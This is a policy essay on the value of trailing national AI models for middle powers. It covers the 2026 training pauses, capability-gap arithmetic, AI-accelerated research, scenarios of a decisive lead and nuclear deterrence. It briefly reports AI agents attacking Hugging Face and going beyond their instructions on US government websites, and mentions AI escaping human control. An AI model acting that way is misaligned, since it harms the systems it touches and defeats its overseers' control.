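To overtake a nearer rival that keeps going, the follower would have to advance more than 3.6 times as fast as the frontier usually does. A pause would help somewhat, because the leader's model would stay fixed and the computing needed to match a fixed model falls quickly. Impatient researchers might also leave a paused laboratory for one that is still training. But the follower would lose the new releases it learns from. Mistral's lag has grown in recent years, so even a doubling of pace would be a large change.

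The objection is much stronger against a middle-power project that aims for the frontier. If the $500 billion coalition that Leicht imagines succeeded, it would become one of the leading developer's nearest rivals.

### The pauses of 2026

Both leading American companies slowed down during 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August) gives two reasons for the company's first slowdown. Its models had attacked Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

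In a further pause, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that news of the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again. It later said this pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The pause can't have crippled OpenAI, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra about six weeks after training resumed.

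Anthropic's delay was longer but narrower. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted better security for its weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

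The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought the delay mattered much less. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the January run can presumably use methods that would not have been ready in November.

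The group expects more from waiting periods, in which a company may not use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The table compares the group's median estimates with the two leads in the earlier example. For OpenAI's pause, the table assumes that progress was delayed by the pause's full length.

| Measure | Postponement | Share of a 5-month lead | Share of an 18-month lead |
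|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days at most | 7% | 2% |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | 2–3 days | 1–2% | Under 1% |
| 14-day wait, kept up for years | About 2 weeks | 9% | 3% |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 40% | 11% |

The postponements given for the two waits apply to the point at which AI can do all AI research. The group expects the longer wait to delay the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. If only American companies had to wait, this delay could use up most or all of a 5-month lead over China, but not much more than a quarter of an 18-month lead over a middle power.

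### The rivals that people name

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues for slowing down because AI has sped up its own development since the summer and a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do enormous damage. Amodei thinks pausing made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

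*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic had earlier said, according to Downes's (2026) commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that one laboratory pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting a wider debate. Condon reported that President Trump rejected "putting on brakes" altogether and told reporters that critics wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

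In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiations for an international slowdown. The disagreement is mostly about how long safety work takes. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead.

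The rivals in these arguments are other American companies, China and authoritarian states in general. Nobody seems to have cited a French, Korean or Japanese model as a reason not to pause. This is only modest evidence that such models don't matter, since an executive or a president looking for a reason to keep going would name China even if others also worried them. But it is consistent with the arithmetic and with the 2026 pauses, which were too short for a distant follower to gain much.

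Financial pressure may also limit pauses more than any follower does. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself, noting that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman thinks the shift towards safety will have a cost but is worth it.

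Followers would matter more if the slowdown lasted as long as Amodei or Lifland would like. Once China had joined, a country 18 months behind could catch up during a two-year halt, and several countries could catch up during a slowdown of many years. The United States and China would then have good reason to want South Korea, Japan and France in the agreement.

### How followers could help

A middle power can also make a pause easier. Amodei's plan starts by placing outside evaluators inside each company, with roughly an employee's access, so that rivals can trust one another's promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* similarly calls for common measurements and shared ways of reporting incidents.

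Von der Leyen, who doesn't think Europe needs to develop frontier models, has joined the call to "pace the frontier". Her position is consistent, because a country can test other people's models without having one of its own. Britain's AI Security Institute already does this, and its tests provide some of the best public evidence on what frontier models can do. Training models probably makes people better at evaluating them, but a small laboratory would be enough to give them that experience.

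A follower's promise may be worth more than it first appears. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

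If such a limit held the leaders at today's level, a country 18 months behind could sign immediately and give up nothing for a year and a half, while its developers caught up. When the limit was later raised, many more teams would start from the same level, with almost no gap between first and second, which is the most dangerous position in the race model. Leaders might therefore refuse a long-lasting limit unless followers also agreed to rules for what happens when it is raised. A country with a capable national project would have something to offer in those talks, although its project would be part of the reason they were needed.

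### What would show that a national model mattered

A company's own records would be the most direct evidence. Before a pause, a developer could write down what would make it end the pause early, including which rivals' progress it was watching. Embedded evaluators could later report whether executives had kept to that list. If a Korean or French model appeared in those records as a reason to resume, that model would have changed a leader's decision.

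Timing could provide weaker evidence. Suppose a leader cut short an announced pause soon after a strong national model came out, when no American or Chinese rival had released anything new. The national model would be a plausible cause, especially if the leader had met none of its stated safety conditions.

Researchers could also run an exercise with people who have worked at frontier laboratories or advised governments on AI. Each participant would be given one of four versions of the same crisis and choose how long to pause. The versions would differ in whether there is a follower 18 months behind and whether the nearest rival is racing or pausing. On the arithmetic above, the follower should make no difference while the nearest rival is racing, and should shorten only the longest pauses when that rival is pausing. If the follower shortened pauses in both cases, leaders would be reacting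 to the number of competitors as well as to the distance of the closest one, which would strengthen the case against funding more competitors.

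## How fast and slow AI progress change the value of a model that lags

A rival 18 months behind gives a leader the same 18 months of room whether AI is improving slowly or quickly. For the country that owns the trailing model, speed matters much more, because it determines how much less the model can do. As with cyber tasks, if ability doubles every D months, a model L months behind trails by a factor of

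2^(L/D).

| Ability doubles every | Gap with a 12-month lag | Gap with a 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 1 month | About 4,000 times | About 17 million times |

Ability is usually measured by task length, a method METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long a task can be before a model's chance of success drops to half. It calls this length the model's time horizon. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the best models' time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023, so the middle row is closest to the present. In that row, if a model two years behind can manage a one-hour job, the best model can manage a 64-hour one, or eight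 working days.

The formula is only a rough guide, partly because it magnifies small errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the choice of method changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if the doubling time is four months, a 10% error in either direction means the gap after 24 months could be anywhere from 44-fold to 102-fold. The largest figure in the table, 17 million hours, has little practical meaning because it is about 8,000 years of one person's work.

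Task length is also a poor measure of usefulness. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI ability has units that always represent the same improvement. A 64-fold gap in task length hardly matters to an office that translates letters. AI may also be improving more slowly at real work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from test scores with what OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If Naam is right, a lag reduces a model's value by less than the table implies.

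In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers spent eight hours making a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out four months later. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. This was a small pilot with a single task, but it suggests that a research team whose AI tools are four months behind may need nearly twice as much staff time for the same work.

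### When AI does the research

The doubling time could itself shrink if AI does more of the work of improving AI. A simple model shows when. Let r be the number of times software ability doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. When ability doubles, AI researchers work twice as fast, but the next improvement is harder to find and takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Each doubling therefore takes

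2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

| r | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| 0.5 | 4, 8, 16, 32 |

With r at 2, the model reaches infinite ability in under 14 months, which is impossible, so some limit would have to stop the growth earlier. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, calls the first case a software intelligence explosion. In 2025 its researchers Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that such an explosion had about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. Three years of progress at today's pace is nine doublings, so a country 12 months behind at the end of that year would trail by a factor of about 500.

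The main objection is that research needs chips to test ideas, as well as researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally. With a fixed stock of chips, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up the discovery of better methods only tenfold. In the simple model above, r would then have to exceed 2, not 1, for the doublings to get faster. If cleverer thinking cannot replace experiments at all, extra AI researchers soon add nothing. But the leading companies keep buying chips, and better methods can reduce the computing that experiments need.

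The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence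 that METR found most informative.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates that for the pace of overall progress to double, better methods must arrive two to three times as fast as before. Growth in training compute provides the rest of the progress. If chips and labour matter equally, labour must be four to nine times as productive, and by now perhaps ten times, because the easiest ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. The two figures are surprisingly close, but Cotra's rests on an assumed formula and the staff's on their impressions of their own work.

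Other evidence suggests that AI is still weak at the part of research that needs judgement. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update included longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A laboratory can work much faster by automating its programming, but if people still have to choose what to try next, that will eventually limit its speed.

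### A steady lag can hide a growing gap

If the frontier speeds up, a follower's lag in months may not change for a long time. Suppose a country is 18 months behind, ability doubles every four months, and the leaders then double their pace while the country keeps its old one. For the next 18 months, its developers will match models the leaders built before speeding up, so the lag stays at 18 months even as the gap in ability grows. If the frontier stops instead, the lag also stays at 18 months until the country catches up, though the gap in ability shrinks.

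| Months after the change | Gap if the frontier doubles its pace | Gap if nothing changes | Gap if the frontier stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 times | 23 times | 23 times |
| 6 | 64 times | 23 times | 8 times |
| 12 | 181 times | 23 times | 3 times |
| 18 | 512 times | 23 times | None |

The lag is 18 months in every cell of this table. If the frontier's pace doubles, the lag starts to grow from that point and reaches 21 months after two years.

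Whether a follower can speed up too depends on its chips and the AI models it can build or use. If it has chips and can build research agents as good as the leaders' old ones, it may go through the same acceleration 18 months later. The gap would then be widest while the leaders were accelerating and would close once they ran into limits. A follower that can subscribe to the newest models might speed up sooner. One that loses access will be slower, as METR's pilot suggests, and one with few chips will have few experiments for extra AI researchers to run.

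Fast progress also gives the leaders more reason to keep their methods secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". When progress is slow, the leaders find fewer new secrets to replace those that leak as researchers change jobs and rivals work out how models were made. The lag is therefore more likely to shrink when progress is slow and to grow when it is fast, and a longer lag further reduces a trailing model's value.

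### The Carnegie Endowment's four scenarios

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) sets out four scenarios based on the speed of AI progress and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. The last column is a judgement about a national model 18 months behind the frontier.

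| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | What the national model is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Keeps basic services running, loses almost every contest |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | The most of the four, if the country can build it |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Very little beside a free download |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Good enough for most work, but so are the alternatives |

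In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. The laboratories learn to block distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips and has the motive and the means to restrict access to the best models. A tax office can still use a national model to sort letters. But if the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every two months, frontier models can handle tasks about 500 times as long as a national model 18 months behind can. Such a model would not help a cyber defender and would give a country little leverage in a negotiation. Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that the best option for some countries is a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

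The case for building a national model is strongest under Tiered Access. The leaders keep their best models for favoured customers, so a country in a lower tier needs an alternative. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects access to become this selective soon. Slow progress keeps the lag tolerable. If ability doubles once a year, a model 18 months behind trails by a factor of less than three. The value of building, however, depends on why the premium is large. A competent national team can build a substitute if the leaders are merely withholding models that others could build, but it will probably struggle as much as everyone else if such models are very hard to build.

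In Transform or Die, cheap alternatives stay close behind a fast-moving frontier. The length of tasks that models can handle doubles every two months, so a free model three months behind the frontier can handle tasks about 180 times as long as a national model 18 months behind can manage. A government that made its hospitals use the national model would harm them, except where it could not trust foreign weights. It would do better to buy chips, train staff to install each new free model within weeks, and help offices reorganise around it.

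Von der Leyen is betting on the Adopt for Advantage scenario, in which almost any recent model is good enough and countries gain by using AI well. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* similarly predicts that competitive open-source and fast-follower models would lower the stakes of the frontier race for many countries. A national model would then be useful mainly for a small language.

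A trailing model is therefore most valuable when progress is slow and the alternatives are poor. That combination may be less likely than the others. Winter-Levy and colleagues point out that their two variables are linked, since progress that depends on enormous computing power may be fast and also favour the leading country. They advise governments to keep their options open and seek leverage in the supply chain, which helps in almost every scenario. A small laboratory fits that advice because it lets a government build more later, whereas a multi-billion programme commits the money before anyone knows which scenario is unfolding.

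### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman published a similar scheme for the US government, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. It describes eight possible worlds, based on whether AI will reach superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged", whether catching up will be easy or hard, and whether China is racing for the frontier.

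Their second question, how easy it is to catch up, concerns one cause of the frontier premium. The premium can last even if catching up is technically easy, because followers still need time and the leaders don't have to sell customers their best models. Sullivan and Feldman also warn that even where breakthroughs spread quickly, letting others reach superintelligence first would create a window of vulnerability. A country that plans to arrive 12 to 24 months later is accepting a long window, and what a leader could do to that country in the meantime depends on how decisive the lead is.

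Whether China races matters to middle powers mainly because it affects what alternatives they have to a national model. Sullivan and Feldman expect Beijing to turn American breakthroughs into cheap exports if superintelligence is possible, catching up is easy and China isn't racing. A national model would then have to compete with low-cost Chinese AI. If catching up is hard and China isn't racing, they expect the United States to offer secure access selectively to its allies and partners, and a national model would matter most to countries that Washington did not favour. They note that American policy, especially export controls, can make catching up harder or easier. Few middle powers have that kind of influence.

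### Early signs of each scenario

No single measurement will reveal which scenario is arriving, but several together should give some warning. The thresholds in this table are judgements.

| Sign | Position in late 2026 | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of task length | About four months | Under two months for a year means fast progress; over a year means slow |
| METR's estimated speed-up with other companies' models included | 1.4 times | Two or more means the acceleration has spread beyond one company |
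| Tests designed by AI that METR's staff find useful | None | Regular success means judgement no longer holds research back |
| Extrapolated task lengths compared with OpenAI's real ones | 33 times as long | A shrinking ratio means that real work is catching up with tests |
| Best downloadable model and the leader on Artificial Analysis's index | 32 and 58 | A wider gap means a larger frontier premium |
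| Time from staff use to public release of a Mythos-level model | Three and a half months | A year or more means access is becoming a privilege |

The first four rows concern speed, and the last two concern the frontier premium. Companies may stop reporting some of these figures when they matter most. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) already found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its own early warning threshold. Governments could make regular assessments like METR's a condition of buying from a laboratory, and could themselves measure the gap in task length between their national model and the frontier.

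These signs are useful only if a government can still change its plans. Noetra's main data centre is due to open in 18 months. By then, frontier models will be able to handle tasks about three times as long as today's if task length doubles every year, 23 times as long if it doubles every four months, and 500 times as long if it doubles every two months. The data centre's chips would be useful in all three cases, but a model designed to today's standard would be useful mainly in the first.

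## What a trailing model can do against a country with a decisive advantage

If one country's AI pulled hundreds of times ahead of everyone else's, other governments might have to obey that country as well as lose business to it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of this danger. An actor has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A country can be much richer and better armed than its rivals without meeting that standard.

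A leading country might gain a decisive advantage by defeating other countries' armed forces, breaking into the computers they depend on, or growing so fast that it produced nearly everything. The last two columns of the table are judgements.

| Route | What the leader would need | How long it might take | What a model 18 months behind could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming nuclear rivals | A way to find every submarine and mobile launcher, destroy them all at once and shoot down any missiles that escape | About ten years, or much less if AI also speeds up factories | Help with hiding and decoys |
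| Drones and other conventional weapons | Better designs and the factories to build them in large numbers | Several years | Help design and run the country's own drones |
| Cyberattack | Lasting access to a rival's best-protected networks | Days to months | Watch networks and install fixes |
| Economic growth | Over half of world output, and a way to stop others copying | Ten years or more | Help firms copy the leader's technology |

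### The argument that a trailing model is useless

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that how good a country's best AI is at AI research will come to decide everything else. Once AI does most of that research, the country with the best AI also improves it fastest, so its lead can only grow. It can then turn that lead into overwhelming military power. The paper predicts that, unless countries agree to prevent this, the superpowers will race until one of them dominates the world, a losing side attacks before it is too late, or the AI escapes human control.

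Middle powers can neither win the race to build the strongest AI nor stop it. They can ally with one superpower and hope it wins, a strategy that *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls "Vassal's Wager". The strategy succeeds only if the superpower builds the strongest AI first, keeps control of it, avoids a major war and then chooses to respect its ally's sovereignty. If each step had a 70% chance of going well once the earlier ones had, all four would go well 24% of the time. A French or Korean model that trails the frontier by 18 months would hardly change any of the four probabilities.

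*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* predicts that middle powers will never catch up if AI can rapidly improve itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a decisive lead could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy".

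Leicht thinks that, even without a war, Europeans could lose the ability to refuse American demands for land, resources or military bases, because they would have too little that the United States needed. He thinks this could happen even if they became richer in absolute terms.

AI has already sped up research at one leading company, although nobody knows how far that will go. It is harder to argue that better AI will lead to usable weapons. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* treats the military usefulness of advanced AI as an open question.

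### From better AI to usable weapons

Armed forces have to build and test a new weapon and learn to use it. Suppose a missile-defence system takes five years to design, four to build and one to bring into service. If AI makes only the design work s times faster, the project takes

5/s + 5 years.

| Speed-up from AI | If only design gets faster | If every stage gets faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 10 years |
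| 10 times | 5.5 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 5.05 years | 5 weeks |

If factories stay slow, a country with a tenfold speed-up finishes only about five months after one with a hundredfold speed-up, assuming they have similar factories and budgets. If AI speeds up the factories too, the leader can go through ten generations of weapons while the follower builds one. A trailing model is therefore worth much more when physical production is the bottleneck.

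Armed forces can be slow to adopt new technology as well. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary interviewed for OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), thinks AI's military effect depends mainly on how well forces absorb it. He compared a force that can't absorb it to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that a leader could overcome these obstacles. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can absorb an attack and still strike back. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to delay the victim's launch, destroy its silos, submarines and mobile launchers, and stop any missiles that survived. Pimpale thinks cost has been the main barrier. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the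 country buying interceptors runs out of money before the country buying missiles. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, the reverse would be true, and the country with interceptors could risk striking first.

That example needs costs to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware only about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the attacker could still add cheap decoys. Pimpale's figures for two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, make even a tenfold cut look ambitious. Production and launches make up 31% to 51% of their spending, so if AI made all their research and administration free, their costs would fall only two- to threefold. Pimpale replies that components would get cheaper too. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000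 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Sam Winter-Levy, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's four scenarios, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, think deterrence will probably hold. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, they stressed how little room for error an attacker has. If it finds each hidden submarine or launcher with probability p, it finds all n of them with probability

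pⁿ.

If an attacker had a 99% chance of finding each launcher, and each search succeeded or failed independently, it would find all of 100 launchers only 37% of the time. A single missed submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. But a new sensor that made the whole ocean transparent could expose every submarine at once, so the danger may arrive suddenly.

Pimpale expects radar satellites to detect the wakes of moving submarines, laser satellites to find those within 200 metres of the surface, and underwater drones to follow them. Winter-Levy points out that seawater blocks most signals, that background noise in the oceans is growing, and that most underwater drones can't stay out for long. As an illustration, Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, which would produce a century of progress in the following decade. They say there are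 still very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

The country hiding its weapons also has cheap ways to respond. Without frontier AI, it can cover roads with netting, build decoy launchers, drive the real ones faster and play recordings of submarines underwater. An attacker also can't rehearse the whole strike, so a president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on a computer's assessment that none of the targets had escaped. But some American planners think even a partly successful strike would be worthwhile, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. They could be tempted to strike first well before they could expect to destroy every weapon.

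The speed of AI progress could change this. Winter-Levy thinks the crucial question is whether that progress turns into military advantage faster than other countries adapt. If it does, there will be periods when a deterrent that worked last year no longer does.

Most middle powers, though, can take only indirect comfort from this argument. South Korea, Japan and Germany have no nuclear weapons and rely on American protection, which is no help if the United States is the dominating country. Britain has nuclear weapons only on submarines and normally keeps one at sea, so an attacker would need to find only one vessel. Its missiles also come from a pool it shares with the US Navy. Unlike most middle powers, North Korea has its own nuclear weapons, and the United States and South Korea can't force it to do much even though their combined economy is about 1,000 times the size of its own.

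Cyberattacks are faster than a military build-up, and attackers would find many flaws before defenders whose models are 18 months behind. But an attacker can't safely test its tools on a rival's nuclear command network, and anything it plants there may be discovered. Winter-Levy calls the record of coercing nuclear-armed states through sanctions, information campaigns and hacking "extremely mixed". Hospitals and power companies don't have the protections of a nuclear command network, so the leading country might use cyberattacks to bully non-nuclear countries long before it could disarm Russia.

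### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could also come to dominate by producing nearly everything. Today's large economies grow at rates that don't depend much on their size, so their relative sizes change slowly. If AI could do all the work, a country could turn output directly into more workers, and larger economies might grow faster. Forethought illustrates this with

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

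where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k sets the overall speed. A bloc that starts with 60% of world output has 67% halfway to the date at which its output becomes infinite, 86% nine-tenths of the way there and 98% when 1% of the time is left. Output can't really become infinite, so the result depends on how long such growth lasts before something stops it.

The bloc has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about 25%, though Britain's rise in the Industrial Revolution suggests that a leader in AI could reach about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. A middle power inside that bloc might share in the growth, but its partners could later outgrow it in the same way.

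The strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world is that others would copy its technology. German factories would use American AI to make better robots, and those robots would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading, which would mean forbidding its own companies from making profitable sales. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that people spy and copy at human speed, so a head start of years, or perhaps months, would be enough.

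*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, simulates a leader and a follower that can each invest, copy and learn from using AI. The leader starts 3 to 24 months ahead. The two economies converge in about a fifth of runs. In 39% to 62% of runs, the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. When AI is improving itself, reaching that gap takes about ten years on average.

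These percentages are not forecasts. Whether the technology gap feeds on itself depends on a number that Sytsma draws evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, and any positive value means that it does. About five-eighths of the runs therefore have a self-widening gap by assumption. Sytsma derives the upper limit from

θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4,

where m is how many times faster AI makes software research, s is the share of software progress that matters for overall quality, and θ is the share of the speed-up that rivals fail to copy. With m at 4, s at a half and θ at a quarter, the result is about 0.5.

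A national laboratory could help most here, because people who build models can copy new methods faster than people who only use them. Halving θ would halve the rate at which the gap compounds, but would not stop it. A shorter head start also helps. When Sytsma cuts it from 24 months to 12, the share of runs that reach a 100-fold gap falls from 62% to 57% if capital moves quickly, and from 58% to 46% if it moves slowly. But a laboratory that stays 18 months behind doesn't shorten the leading country's head start.

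Sytsma also tests what happens if the follower tries to hold the leader back once the income gap reaches fivefold. Strong restrictions on the leader's chips and growth prevent a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs where AI isn't improving itself, but in only 12% of those where it is. Restrictions work better when imposed earlier. A 100-fold gap would not necessarily let the leader force others to obey, and Sytsma doesn't claim that it would.

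### What a trailing model could add

A trailing model could help run defences that don't need the best AI. It could schedule the movements of mobile launchers, monitor military networks overnight and steer cheap drones. Pruet and colleagues note that the war in Ukraine has shown how unmanned systems can threaten large weapons platforms. A drone that can recognise a tank remains useful when the enemy has a better model, at least until the enemy finds a way to fool it.

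Hiding from a stronger model is riskier. If a government has published its model's weights and uses the model to place decoys, the leading country could run a copy to predict where they are. The government would do better to choose the locations at random, which requires no AI.

A country could also use a trailing model to look for signs of what the leader is building. Satellite photographs show new data centres, shipyards and launch sites, and a model does not need to be at the frontier to count them. The country would be much less likely to detect a breakthrough in software. Winter-Levy warns that the United States could become much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects without any rival finding out.

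Better information might not make anyone safer, because it would alarm any government that had not already been imagining the worst, even though it would calm one that had. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that countries that can see they are losing will attack while they still can. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney describes a similar argument by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who think countries will hack or even bomb a rival's data centres to stop it from building superintelligence, AI that outperforms people in every strategically important field. Pruet and colleagues think a country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but has more reason to strike if a decisive advantage could arrive abruptly.

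### Binding a leader without matching it

A middle power that can't match the leader might still get it to accept limits. In a more recent plan, Forethought proposes that middle powers first keep as much economic and military power as they can, then use it to make sure an American superintelligence would refuse to help crush them. Success at either stage would be enough.

The first stage depends mainly on access to frontier AI. Middle powers would host American data centres, invest in the leading companies and support the United States abroad in return for guaranteed access. They would also build factories, and the nuclear powers among them would keep the ability to strike back. If the United States refused access, they would turn to China. They might even demand a way to destroy American data centres in case the United States broke its promise.

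Some of these threats would be hard to believe. A threat to turn to China depends on China offering access good enough to replace America's, but China's best public models trail America's and it has proposed export controls of its own. A country that relies on American troops for its defence is unlikely to blow up an American data centre.

Countries such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could also withhold chips or the machines that make them, whether or not they have a national model. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the superpowers will replace these suppliers within "a handful of years", so this leverage is most useful if countries use it early.

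In the second stage, the United States would design its superintelligence to refuse to attack middle powers or interfere with their sovereignty. Americans could still grow as rich as they liked, so they might think this a small concession for peaceful cooperation. But Forethought also gives a pessimistic case, in which a binding refusal would have to survive any attempt to retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one, so Americans would have to hand over military and political power permanently. Middle powers checking the promise would have to predict who would win a conflict within the United States over control of the AI, rather than just inspect the AI itself.

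The pessimistic case seems stronger. Anyone who can retrain a model can remove the refusals built into it, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek-R1. More modest demands look achievable. Middle powers could ask to see the rules that the US government's AI systems follow, and press for military AI that obeys international law. Forethought wants them to start now, because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

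Forethought does not recommend that middle powers develop frontier models, and a trailing model has no role in either stage. A small laboratory could still help with the second stage by judging whether a promised safeguard would survive retraining.

### How to recognise a decisive lead

Some signs of a decisive lead would be easier to see than others.

| Route | Sign that the lead is becoming decisive | Would outsiders notice? |
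|---|---|---|
| Disarming nuclear rivals | Stopping a missile and its decoys costs less than building them, and sensors can follow every submarine | They would see the satellites and interceptors, but perhaps not the software |
| Cyberattack | Well-protected military networks fail repeatedly, and nobody can find out why | The victim would, but might not tell anyone |
| Economic growth | One bloc passes half of world output and forbids sales that would make it money | Yes |
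| Any route | A nuclear-armed state gives up territory or changes its government under threat, without a war | Yes, but too late |

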